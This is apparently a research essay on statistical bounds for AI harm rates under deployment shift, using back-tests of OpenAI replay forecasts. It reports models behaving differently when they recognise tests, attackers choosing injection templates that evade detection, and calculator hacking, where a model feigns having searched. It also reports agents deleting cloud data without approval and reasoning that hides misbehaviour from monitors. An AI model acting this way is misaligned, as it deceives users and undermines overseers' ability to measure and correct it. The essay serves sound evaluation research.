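| New share of use | Response-level bound | Group-level bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 8.9% | 5.5% |

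With 1% new use, each bound rises by nearly one percentage point. To meet a 1% limit with the group-level bound, the evaluator would have to show that new use is no more than about 0.5%.

The correction makes the extreme assumption that every response to a new prompt is harmful. An evaluator who can justify an upper limit h below 100% on the harm rate of new use can replace the last term with εh. If new use were no more dangerous than attempted misuse, which has a harm rate of 5%, then a 1% share of new use would raise the group-level bound by about 0.05 percentage points. But nobody has tested these prompts, so the evaluator has to justify h indirectly, for example with evidence that a separate filter catches most harmful output whatever the prompt.

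R may also include prompts that P could have produced, so an evaluator can use R to model a surge in a rare kind of request that the KL ball could otherwise cover only with a very large radius.

### Estimating the new share

The evaluator can use data to set an upper limit on ε, the share of deployed prompts that are of a new kind, but cannot do so for the KL divergence. If the evaluator checks 2,000 deployed prompts and finds none of a new kind, the 95% upper limit on ε is 0.15%. If 10 of the 2,000 are new, the limit is 0.85%.

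This works only if the evaluator can recognise a new kind of prompt. The evaluator might compare each deployed prompt with the most similar prompts in the evaluation and call it new if none is close. Some prompts will look new only because the evaluation sample missed them, which makes ε too high and the bound more conservative. Applying the same rule to a second sample of old traffic would show how often this happens. A prompt with a new disguise may also resemble an old one and be missed, which is worse because it makes ε too low. The estimate also doesn't show that the remaining prompts lie in the KL ball.

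Before release there are no deployed prompts to check, but a developer can measure how much of the first month's traffic in earlier launches had no counterpart in the sample taken beforehand. If the developer plans to add attachments and expects 3% of messages to include them, ε is at least 3%, and it would be better to collect and test such messages than to publish a bound that assumes they all cause harm. Chen and colleagues choose ε by validation when they have no deployment samples. That is reasonable for tuning a decision, but a value that performs well in validation isn't necessarily an upper limit on the share of new use.

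An evaluator who can't defend a value of ε can decline to publish a bound. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, built this option into a method for systems that must answer at least a set share of new traffic while keeping errors below a limit. They assume that no likelihood ratio exceeds a known cap, which rules out new prompts entirely. They prove that even under this assumption, no method can work for every such shift without more information about the ratios, whatever the sample size. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued a certificate in 583 when given the exact ratios and in 8 when it had to estimate them. None of those certificates was false. On a real shift between two sets of reading-comprehension questions, SQuAD and NewsQA, the method declined to issue a certificate.

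### Deliberate attackers

Attackers choose prompts to cause harm, so they resemble the imaginary opponent in the worst-case calculation more closely than other users do, most of whom change their prompts for reasons unrelated to harm.

A KL ball can describe attackers who copy prompts that already exist. Suppose attempted misuse stays at 1% of use, but everyone who attempts it switches to the 10 prompts that worked in the evaluation. Their harm rate rises from 5% to 100%, and the overall rate rises to about 1.1%. The divergence is 0.01 × ln 20, or 0.03 nats, which is within the 0.1-nat radius, so the response-level bound of 4.1% still holds.

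*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested an attacker of this kind against AI agents that might follow malicious instructions hidden in material they read. The attacker knew which model it faced and chose among three to six published templates for the instructions, using half of the test runs to choose and the other half to measure the result. Its choice cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 flagged the hidden instructions from 22.6% to 3.0%. If six templates were equally common, always using one of them would add ln 6, or 1.8 nats, to the divergence of attack traffic. If attacks were 1% of use, this would add 0.018 nats to the overall divergence.

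Suppose an attacker writes new prompts that always succeed, and these grow to 1% of use. The KL divergence then depends on how probable those prompts were under P.

| Probability of the attack under P | Harm it causes | Smallest divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% of use | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million | 1% of use | 0.082 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 1% of use | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1% of use | 2.2 |
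| 0 | 1% of use | infinite |

The harm is the same in every row, but the divergence increases because the prompt is less like anything ordinary users would send. Attackers can make prompts as unusual as they like. One particular string of about 50 random keyboard characters, copied from one attacker to the next, is enough to reach the divergence in the fourth row. Fixing the weaknesses evaluators know about also pushes attackers towards less familiar prompts. No fixed radius can therefore cover attackers who can keep inventing new prompts.

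Their share of use is a better quantity to limit. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, write the rate of attack-induced violations as the share of cases under attack multiplied by the violation rate in those cases. Applied to a KL bound, with attackers making up a share a of use and succeeding with probability v, this gives

harm rate ≤ (1 − a)B + av.

With v = 100%, this is the same as the ε correction. Tests by skilled attackers can justify a lower v, but only for attackers with similar skill and resources. The developer can partly control a through account bans and rate limits, but more people can quickly start using an attack once it is published.

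An overall rate can also hide complete failure under attack. Rahman and colleagues studied agents whose tool calls contain fields, such as an email's recipient or a payment account, that hidden text may be planted to change. On one benchmark, a control designed to keep the average violation rate below 10% achieved 2.9%, yet it let through every attacked field that determined where an action would go. An evaluator should therefore report v as well as the overall bound. Rahman and colleagues also use the word "certificate" only when the data are interchangeable with the calibration data or the system has been recalibrated under the new conditions. Otherwise they report only how often the limits held.

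### Evaluations with held-out harm categories

Bhatti and Vaddina's main experiment shows how much extra harm can result from choosing a model based on familiar harms when new ones appear. They were studying routers, which send each request to one of several models, and needed a single model for comparison. They chose the model with the least harm on one part of the data, measured its harm on the rest, and compared that with the harm from the model that turned out to be least harmful there.

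One of their data sets contained 44 models' responses to 393 harmful requests in seven categories, with the combined verdicts of two automated judges. They first split the requests at random, then repeated the experiment with whole categories held out. The table gives the additional harm from having to choose in advance.

| Models to choose from | Random split | Categories held out |
|---|---|---|
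| 2 | 0.26 percentage points | 4.54 percentage points |
| 44 | 3.05 percentage points | 11.27 percentage points |

When all 44 models were available, the one chosen in advance gave harmful responses to 11.3% of requests in the held-out categories on average, although in each test some other model gave none. On AgentDojo, a test of agents under attack, the loss from choosing in advance rose from 0.3–0.4 points under random splits to 2.7–2.8 points when whole groups of tasks were held out.

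The size of the effect is uncertain. With 44 models, it falls from 11.3 points to 1.2 if only one of the two judges is used. Removing copyright requests, which made up about a quarter of the data, cuts the difference between the two kinds of split from 4.1 points to 1.1 for pairs of models. Bhatti and Vaddina selected seven safety data sets by rules fixed in advance, and three of them passed the preregistered statistical test.

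These figures measure the loss from choosing the wrong model, not the change in one model's harm rate, so an evaluator can't use them as ε or h. They are still evidence against using a response-level KL bound to choose between models for unfamiliar harms, because an evaluator using that bound would have chosen the same wrong model.

An evaluator can apply the same design to a bound by leaving out one category at a time. Without attempted misuse, the example has 17 harmful responses to 19,800 prompts, or 0.086%, and a worst-case harm rate of 3.6% at 0.1 nats. The harm rate for attempted misuse is 5%, so this bound would fail for a deployment that consisted only of misuse. If the evaluator allows for 1% new use, the bound rises to 4.6%, far above the actual harm rate of 0.135% when misuse is 1% of use.

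### Changes in how the model responds

The second assumption is that each prompt's harm probability, h(x), stays the same, but many things can change it after a test. For example, a company that builds on the model may add a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. If the evaluator counts these instructions as part of the prompt, the company's users send prompts outside the support. If the evaluator counts them as part of the system, h(x) has changed. Either way, the evaluation doesn't cover the new instructions. The same is true of tools, since a live search engine can return text that no simulated tool produced.

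Long conversations cause a less obvious problem. Each prompt in the example includes the preceding conversation, with replies written by an earlier version of the assistant. After release, the new version continues from its own replies. If it gives in to users slightly more often early in a conversation, later messages will arrive in contexts that the earlier version rarely created, which a test of one response per prompt can't detect.

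The effect of a model update on safety is also hard to predict. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies cases in which further training on harmless data makes a model less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that such training can make a model look more or less safe, depending on the benchmark and the grader. An evaluator can therefore infer little about the new version from a bound computed for the old one.

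The best way to handle changes the developer controls is to rerun the evaluation with the actual system prompts, tools and model version. Conversations should continue for several turns, with the new model writing all its own replies. But rerunning the evaluation can't remove changes in behaviour that testing itself causes.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between the two in all six models it examined. That difference affects a bound only if it changes the models' responses.

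Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, tested this in three open models. They found an internal pattern that accompanied reasoning about being tested, then edited the models' weights to weaken or strengthen it. They gave each version 150 harmful tasks that named real institutions, such as forging a university transcript, and counted how often it called the tool each task required.

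| Model | Unaltered | Test recognition weakened | Test recognition strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

For Qwen3, a test would have underestimated compliance by half. For the other two models, weakening test recognition made compliance less common, so a test would have overestimated it. When the models had to write a harmful text instead of calling a tool, Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change, though they suspected that their automated judge missed partial compliance.

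Evidence from a commercial model suggests that testing underestimates the harm rate. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes experiments in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. This made the model mention testing less often and misbehave more.

Such experiments may exaggerate the effect of test recognition, because an edit that weakens recognition can also weaken the tendency to refuse. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in QwQ-32B in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found the internal units whose activity differed most when the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held 30,000 of them at their usual values. On questions where the model never mentioned testing, with or without the intervention,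 refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of randomly chosen units fixed reduced refusals only to 54.5%.

They then divided the fall in refusals among its possible causes. The absence of written remarks about testing explained 4% to 10% of it. About half came from the units' direct contribution to refusing, which has nothing to do with recognising a test. The remainder, 39% to 47%, is an upper limit on the effect of recognising a test without mentioning it.

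Weakening QwQ-32B's recognition of tests made it less likely to carry out harmful tasks in the first study but less likely to refuse harmful requests in the second. The studies used different tasks and interventions, which may explain these opposite effects. Another possible reason is that models reason about tests in more than one way. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of ability than when it treated them as tests of safety.

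In other experiments the effect was small. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far a model's own values bias its answers, found only somewhat less bias when the model's reasoning mentioned evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%.

An evaluator can't rule out that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour just by checking that the model never mentions one. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints to Python code more often in test-like settings. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable remark about testing. The gap between test-like and ordinary settings was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in a smaller one. These models were trained to behave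 this way, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. But according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model apparently recognised the test.

### Adding a term for changed responses

Suppose that, for every prompt, the probability of a harmful response is at most τ higher in deployment than in the test. If B is the prompt-level bound, the harm rate under any Q in the ball is then at most B + τ. Allowing for new use as well gives

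harm rate ≤ (1 − ε)(B + τ) + ε.

The limit τ has to hold for every prompt, or at least on average under Q. An average under P isn't enough, because users may send more of the prompts whose responses changed most.

The new term exceeds the KL bound whenever τ is greater than B. For rare harms, a small τ is enough. In the example, where the group-level bound is 0.5%, a τ of half a percentage point would double the bound. A τ of 10 points would raise it to 10.5%, of which reweighting accounts for only about a twentieth.

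A single τ for all prompts is probably too pessimistic, because the large effects above were all on harmful requests. The evaluator can instead raise the harm rate only for attempted misuse and recompute the group-level bound. Feng and colleagues measured a fall in refusals of about 10 percentage points. If the harm rate for attempted misuse rises by 10 points, from 5% to 15%, the bound becomes 1.3%. If it rises by 21.7 points, as Qwen3's compliance did, the bound becomes 2.2%.

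The response-level bound can cover changes of this size without an extra term. Raising the misuse group's harm rate from 5% to 15% adds 0.07 nats within that group, but only 0.0007 nats overall, because the group makes up 1% of use. The evaluator should measure this divergence on prompts paired with verdicts rather than with the full text of responses. Otherwise, a model update that only changed the wording of answers could push the divergence past any reasonable radius. The response-level bound is still limited, because if every prompt's harm probability rose by 4 points, the overall rate would be above 4.1% even with no change in what users sent.

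An evaluator who wants to support a 1% limit has to use the tighter group-level bound, which leaves little room for changed behaviour. The misuse group's harm rate could rise to about 11% before the bound passed 1%, and sampling error alone puts the upper limit for that rate at nearly 10%.

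## Testing the bound against real deployments

The direct way to test a KL bound is a *back-test*. The evaluator records the bound before release, measures the same harm in a random sample of real use afterwards, and checks whether the measured rate exceeds the bound.

### Freezing the bound

Before release, the evaluator should write down the bound and everything that could affect the comparison, including the definition of harm, the grader and its instructions, the unit of use, the radius, the allowance for error, and the dates and size of the later sample. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can change one of these details and rerun the comparison.

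The same grader has to mark both samples. If the evaluator replaced a grader that catches 90% of harmful responses with one that catches 60%, the measured harm rate would fall by about a third even if the model behaved as before. An evaluator who corrected the bound for missed harms should also correct the later measurement.

A back-test shows whether the observed harm rate exceeded the bound and gives the *overshoot*, which is the bound divided by the observed rate. Both results are needed because a bound of 100% can never be exceeded, even when it is far above the observed rate.

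Suppose the evaluator in the example published two bounds at a radius of 0.1 nats, both allowing for sampling error. Response-level reweighting gives 4.5%, and reweighting only the five prompt groups gives 1.05%. After release, the evaluator grades 20,000 randomly chosen responses. The table shows the expected results for the change in the mix of groups, with and without the surge in disguised misuse requests.

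| Deployment | Harmful responses | Harm rate | Group-level bound, 1.05% | Response-level bound, 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of groups | 59 | 0.29% | Holds, overshoot 3.6 | Holds, overshoot 15 |
| New mix and disguised requests | 246 | 1.23% | Fails | Holds, overshoot 3.7 |

With 246 harmful responses, the 95% lower limit on the harm rate is 1.10%, so chance in the later sample is unlikely to explain the failure. The evaluator can find the cause by checking each group. The harm rate for attempted misuse would be 36%, although the group-level bound allowed at most about 10%.

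One successful back-test is weak evidence that the bounds are reliable. Even if 60 independent back-tests all succeeded, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that such bounds fail less than 4.9% of the time. Twenty kinds of harm measured on one release don't count as 20 independent tests, because a single fault in the evaluation can affect many of them. A success also doesn't show that the deployment distribution was inside the KL ball, since most changes in what people ask have little effect on the harm rate.

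### OpenAI's forecasts

Williams and colleagues published the closest example of such a test. They replayed old ChatGPT conversations through newer models to forecast how often each would misbehave, then measured the actual rates after release. They tested point forecasts, which are single best estimates, and did not compute KL bounds.

The test used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each deployment of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final response in each conversation, real or replayed, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

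The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the replay more realistic. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the production results until 21 April. The production sample covered days 7 to 21 after release.

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first set each rate equal to the previous model's. The second converted scores from the Challenging Prompts test into production rates, using the relationship seen in three earlier models. That test covered nine of the 20 categories.

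They scored each forecast by its *negative log-likelihood*. For a forecast p and K flagged responses among N, this is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. If q is the observed rate K/N, the score equals

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

plus an amount that is the same for every forecast. This expression is the left side of the yes-or-no equation for the worst-case harm rate. The score therefore ranks forecasts by how many nats separate them from the outcome.

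| Compared with | Categories where replay did better | Average score of replay | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | Slightly worse | 0.66 |
| Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | Better | 0.047 |

The study found no evidence that replay beats assuming no change. The result against Challenging Prompts is also weaker than the original p-value of 0.006 would indicate. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error in their Challenging Prompts forecasts, which made those forecasts better. They say the corrected result should not count as confirmatory. They also corrected a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was.

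Replay was more useful when behaviour changed. In 8 of the 11 categories whose production rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, its estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous model's rate was. The same was true in 3 of the other 9 categories. Across all three forecast releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors about ten times as large. According to the paper, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

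A third test looked for misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. An automated audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new type. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new type occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses, assuming the audit would have found any type with at least ten examples in the sample. The audit method's only known success is *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. An audit of replayed conversations would have found this in GPT-5.1 before release.

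The production rate for GPT-5.4 was higher than the forecast in 12 of the 20 categories, and more than twice as high in 5. None of these forecasts was an upper bound, so anyone publishing them as limits would have had to add a margin.

### Prompts or the test environment

A forecast made by replay can fail because users send different prompts after release, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions the model works in. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying conversations from both deployments through GPT-5.4.

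- To measure the error from the environment, they compared GPT-5.4's replayed responses to its own production conversations with its actual production responses. The prompts came from the same deployment, so the conditions had to explain any difference beyond chance.
- To measure the error from the prompts, they compared GPT-5.4's replayed responses to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment with its replayed responses to conversations from its own. The conditions were the same, so only the conversations differed.

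The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed responses and the production software.

Tools are harder to reproduce. If a coding agent deletes a file during a replay, the file must be missing when the agent looks for it later, but it isn't safe to let an untested model delete files on a live system. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That share rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after they gave the imitator the original session,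 a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

The model's ability to recognise tests is unlikely to explain much of the forecast error. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of production conversations it labelled that way. Its written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test 0.018% of the time in production, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in conventional alignment tests. The rate of such mentions in replay was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate.

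Like the forecasts, the back-test omits business, API and some other traffic, because the researchers excluded it from both the old and the new ChatGPT samples. A successful back-test therefore gives no information about harm in that traffic.

### A 21-fold miss within a tiny radius

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. A prediction that assumed no change would have been 11.0, too low by a factor of only 3.2.

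If q is the observed rate and p the predicted one, the KL divergence between them is

0.000352 ln(35.2/1.7) + 0.999648 ln(0.999648/0.999983) ≈ 0.0007 nats.

This is the *event-level* divergence, which is computed only from whether each response is a case of calculator hacking. By the data-processing inequality, it can't exceed the divergence between the full distributions of prompts and responses.

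The table gives the same calculation for four categories that the forecasts underestimated. The last two columns show the response-level worst case at 0.1 nats, ignoring sampling error, and how far it exceeds the observed rate.

| Behaviour | Predicted per 100,000 | Observed per 100,000 | Smallest radius that covers it (nats) | Worst case at 0.1 nats | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 0.0010 | 4.0% | 12 |
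| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.0007 | 1.7% | 48 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 0.0001 | 2.3% | 71 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.00003 | 1.6% | 350 |

Covering a 2.5-fold error for fabricated facts takes a larger radius than covering a 21-fold error for calculator hacking, because fabricated facts are more common. A radius of 0.0011 nats would have covered all 20 categories. A radius of 0.1 nats would also have covered them, but the bound for extremism would have been about 350 times the observed rate.

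These results do not justify a radius of 0.0011 nats. In the running example, that radius gives a response-level bound of 0.34%, but the disguised misuse requests would push the harm rate to more than three times that.

A bound with a radius of 0.1 nats would have covered the calculator-hacking error because KL bounds are so loose for rare events. An evaluator would normally justify the radius with evidence about how much prompts change, but Williams and colleagues trace this error mainly to the environment. The bound's success would therefore not have shown that the radius suited the change in prompts or that the test environment was adequate.

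If the replay had provided no browser tool, calculator hacking would have been impossible in the test. Finding no cases in 200,000 responses would have given a 95% upper limit of 1.5 per 100,000 and a worst case of about 1.7%. That bound would also have held, even though the test couldn't have revealed the behaviour.

The same fault could easily push the observed rate of a more common harm above its bound. If the predicted rate were 1%, a 21-fold error would put the observed rate at 21%, well above the worst case of 8.1% at 0.1 nats. An evaluator should therefore test the environment separately, by replaying the current model on its own traffic before using the same setup for a new model. If the replayed and actual rates differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator needs to repair the environment or add an explicit allowance for changed responses, because a larger radius would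 only hide the problem.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't run this kind of back-test on private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of older chatbot conversations. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

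WildChat probably does not match current use closely. Sheahan and Carroll note that about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and that 3% were only a greeting. The KL divergence of current traffic from WildChat is probably large. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, which is further evidence that a large shift in prompts can have a modest effect on harm rates.

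WildChat can also reveal failures specific to a new model. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking occurred at similar rates in its responses to WildChat conversations and in production, although much older models originally answered those conversations.

Across five OpenAI models, 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. An outside evaluator could use this record to set a margin without a KL ball. A WildChat rate of 10 per 100,000 would give a limit of 110 per 100,000, or 0.11%, compared with 2.3% for the KL worst case at 0.1 nats. The narrower margin assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Evaluators shouldn't apply it to agents, for which Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors, and no comparable check exists for other companies' models.

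Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer may care less about the average harm rate than about whether any of a million users will obtain, say, usable instructions for a chemical weapon. The most dangerous prompts in a large deployment may be too rare to appear in a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the highest harm probabilities in such a test to predict how dangerous those prompts will be.

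The evaluator first estimates the harm probability h(x) for perhaps 1,000 prompts, converts each estimate into a score, −ln(−ln h(x)), and keeps the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls nearly linearly with that score in the upper tail. The evaluator fits a line to the ten scores and extends it to the size of the deployment.

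Suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a harm probability h of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln h falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or three quarters of its earlier value. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln h by three quarters. At 1 in 100,000 it is 3.89, so the forecast harm probability for the riskiest prompt in a deployment of 100,000 prompts is about 2%.

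Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. In most tests, h(x) was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could read directly from the model. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

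| Forecast quantity | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harm probability among the prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen harm probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Errors are measured in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10. The forecasts of the highest harm probability were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They are useful as estimates but, like the forecasts made by replay, they aren't upper bounds.

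In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. When a prompt in the larger set had a harm probability above 50% but no test prompt did, the method predicted that such a prompt would appear 75% of the time. Sampling enough responses takes a lot of compute, which the importance sampling used by Angell and colleagues could reduce.

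This method assumes that test prompts and deployed prompts come from the same distribution, so it allows for a larger number of prompts but not for a different mix, which is what a KL bound covers. An evaluator can combine the two by assuming how much more common the riskiest prompts become. If they all become 27 times as common, as the disguised requests did, a deployment of 100,000 prompts should contain about as many of them as an unshifted deployment of 2.7 million. In the example above, this raises the forecast from about 2% to about 8%.

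Jones and colleagues compared sets of synthetic prompts, at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, rather than actual deployments. They leave the effect of distribution shift to later work and note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI missed its next chance to run a back-test. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with production because the replay system had changed so much since it made them. An evaluator who improves a measurement system should keep the old version running until they have checked the last forecast made with it.

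The card does report a check of the environment. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own production conversations and compared the two sets of rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To judge which errors were larger than chance would explain, OpenAI calculated the range that would contain the ratio of two equal rates about 90% of the time. If k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of flagged responses in the two samples, the ratio should lie between 1/F and F, where

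F = exp(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)).

The errors for disallowed content were mostly within this range, but several for misaligned behaviour were outside it, so the environment still needed work. By the same formula, chance can't explain the calculator-hacking error for GPT-5.4. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 in about 200,000 replayed conversations is about three cases, which gives a factor F of about 2.6, while the actual error was a factor of 21.

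OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 when employees used it for coding. OpenAI then monitored internal use and found increases similar in size to those it had forecast, although it gives no figures for the comparison.

To forecast GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in deployment, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The system card contains no matching measurement from later use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. That gap is a reason for caution, but excluding the tasks in which either model showed such awareness hardly changed the comparison between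 them.

### When to set a new radius or run a new evaluation

A back-test covers one period, and behaviour can change afterwards. Williams and colleagues found that the median category varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one deployment to the next. Updates to system prompts may explain part of this. An evaluator should therefore repeat the measurement for as long as anyone relies on the bound, and decide in advance which results will end that reliance.

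The table gives possible monthly rules for the example's group-level bound of 1.05%. Each rule's threshold for harmful responses keeps the chance of a false alarm over 12 months below about 5%, even if the true rate equals its limit.

| Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses in a random 20,000 | 250 or more | Withdraw the bound and run a new evaluation |
| Harmful responses to 600 misuse attempts | 81 or more | Find the prompts responsible and run a new evaluation |
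| Divergence between the old and new mixes of groups | 95% upper limit above 0.05 nats, half the radius | Draw a new reference sample from current traffic and reconsider the radius |
| New kinds of prompt among 2,000 checked, if the claim allows for 1% | 13 or more | Test the new prompts and raise the allowance |

With the disguised requests, the rule based on the overall harm rate might not trigger for several months, because the evaluator would expect 246 harmful responses a month, just under the first threshold. The misuse rule would trigger almost at once, because about 217 of the 600 responses would be harmful. For rarer harms, even much larger samples may be too small. At GPT-5.4's production rate for disallowed responses about violence, 20,000 responses would contain about three cases.

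The smallest radius that would have covered an observed harm rate can be smaller than the shift that caused it, so the evaluator shouldn't adopt that radius after a bound fails. For a harm rate of 1.23%, the smallest response-level radius is 0.016 nats, but the shift was 0.092 nats. A larger radius is appropriate when the mix of prompts has changed more than expected. If the harm rate within a group has risen or new kinds of prompt have appeared, the evaluator needs new test results.

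The evaluator should stop relying on the bound, without waiting for a statistical test, after events such as a new model version, system prompt or tool, or any weakening of the safeguards. When the grader changes, the evaluator should run the old and new graders on the same responses before comparing months, because a fall in flagged responses may mean only that the new grader misses more. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools, but Astra's system card reports that the model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models. The evaluator therefore has to keep measuring the grader's sensitivity as well as the harm rate.

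A single severe incident can also justify a pause. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, then turned the observed failures into new tests. It reports that improving on those tests made the model safer in production. Such tests help developers fix known failures, but they are not a random sample of use, so the evaluator still has to draw a new reference sample from traffic and run the repaired model on it to compute a new bound.
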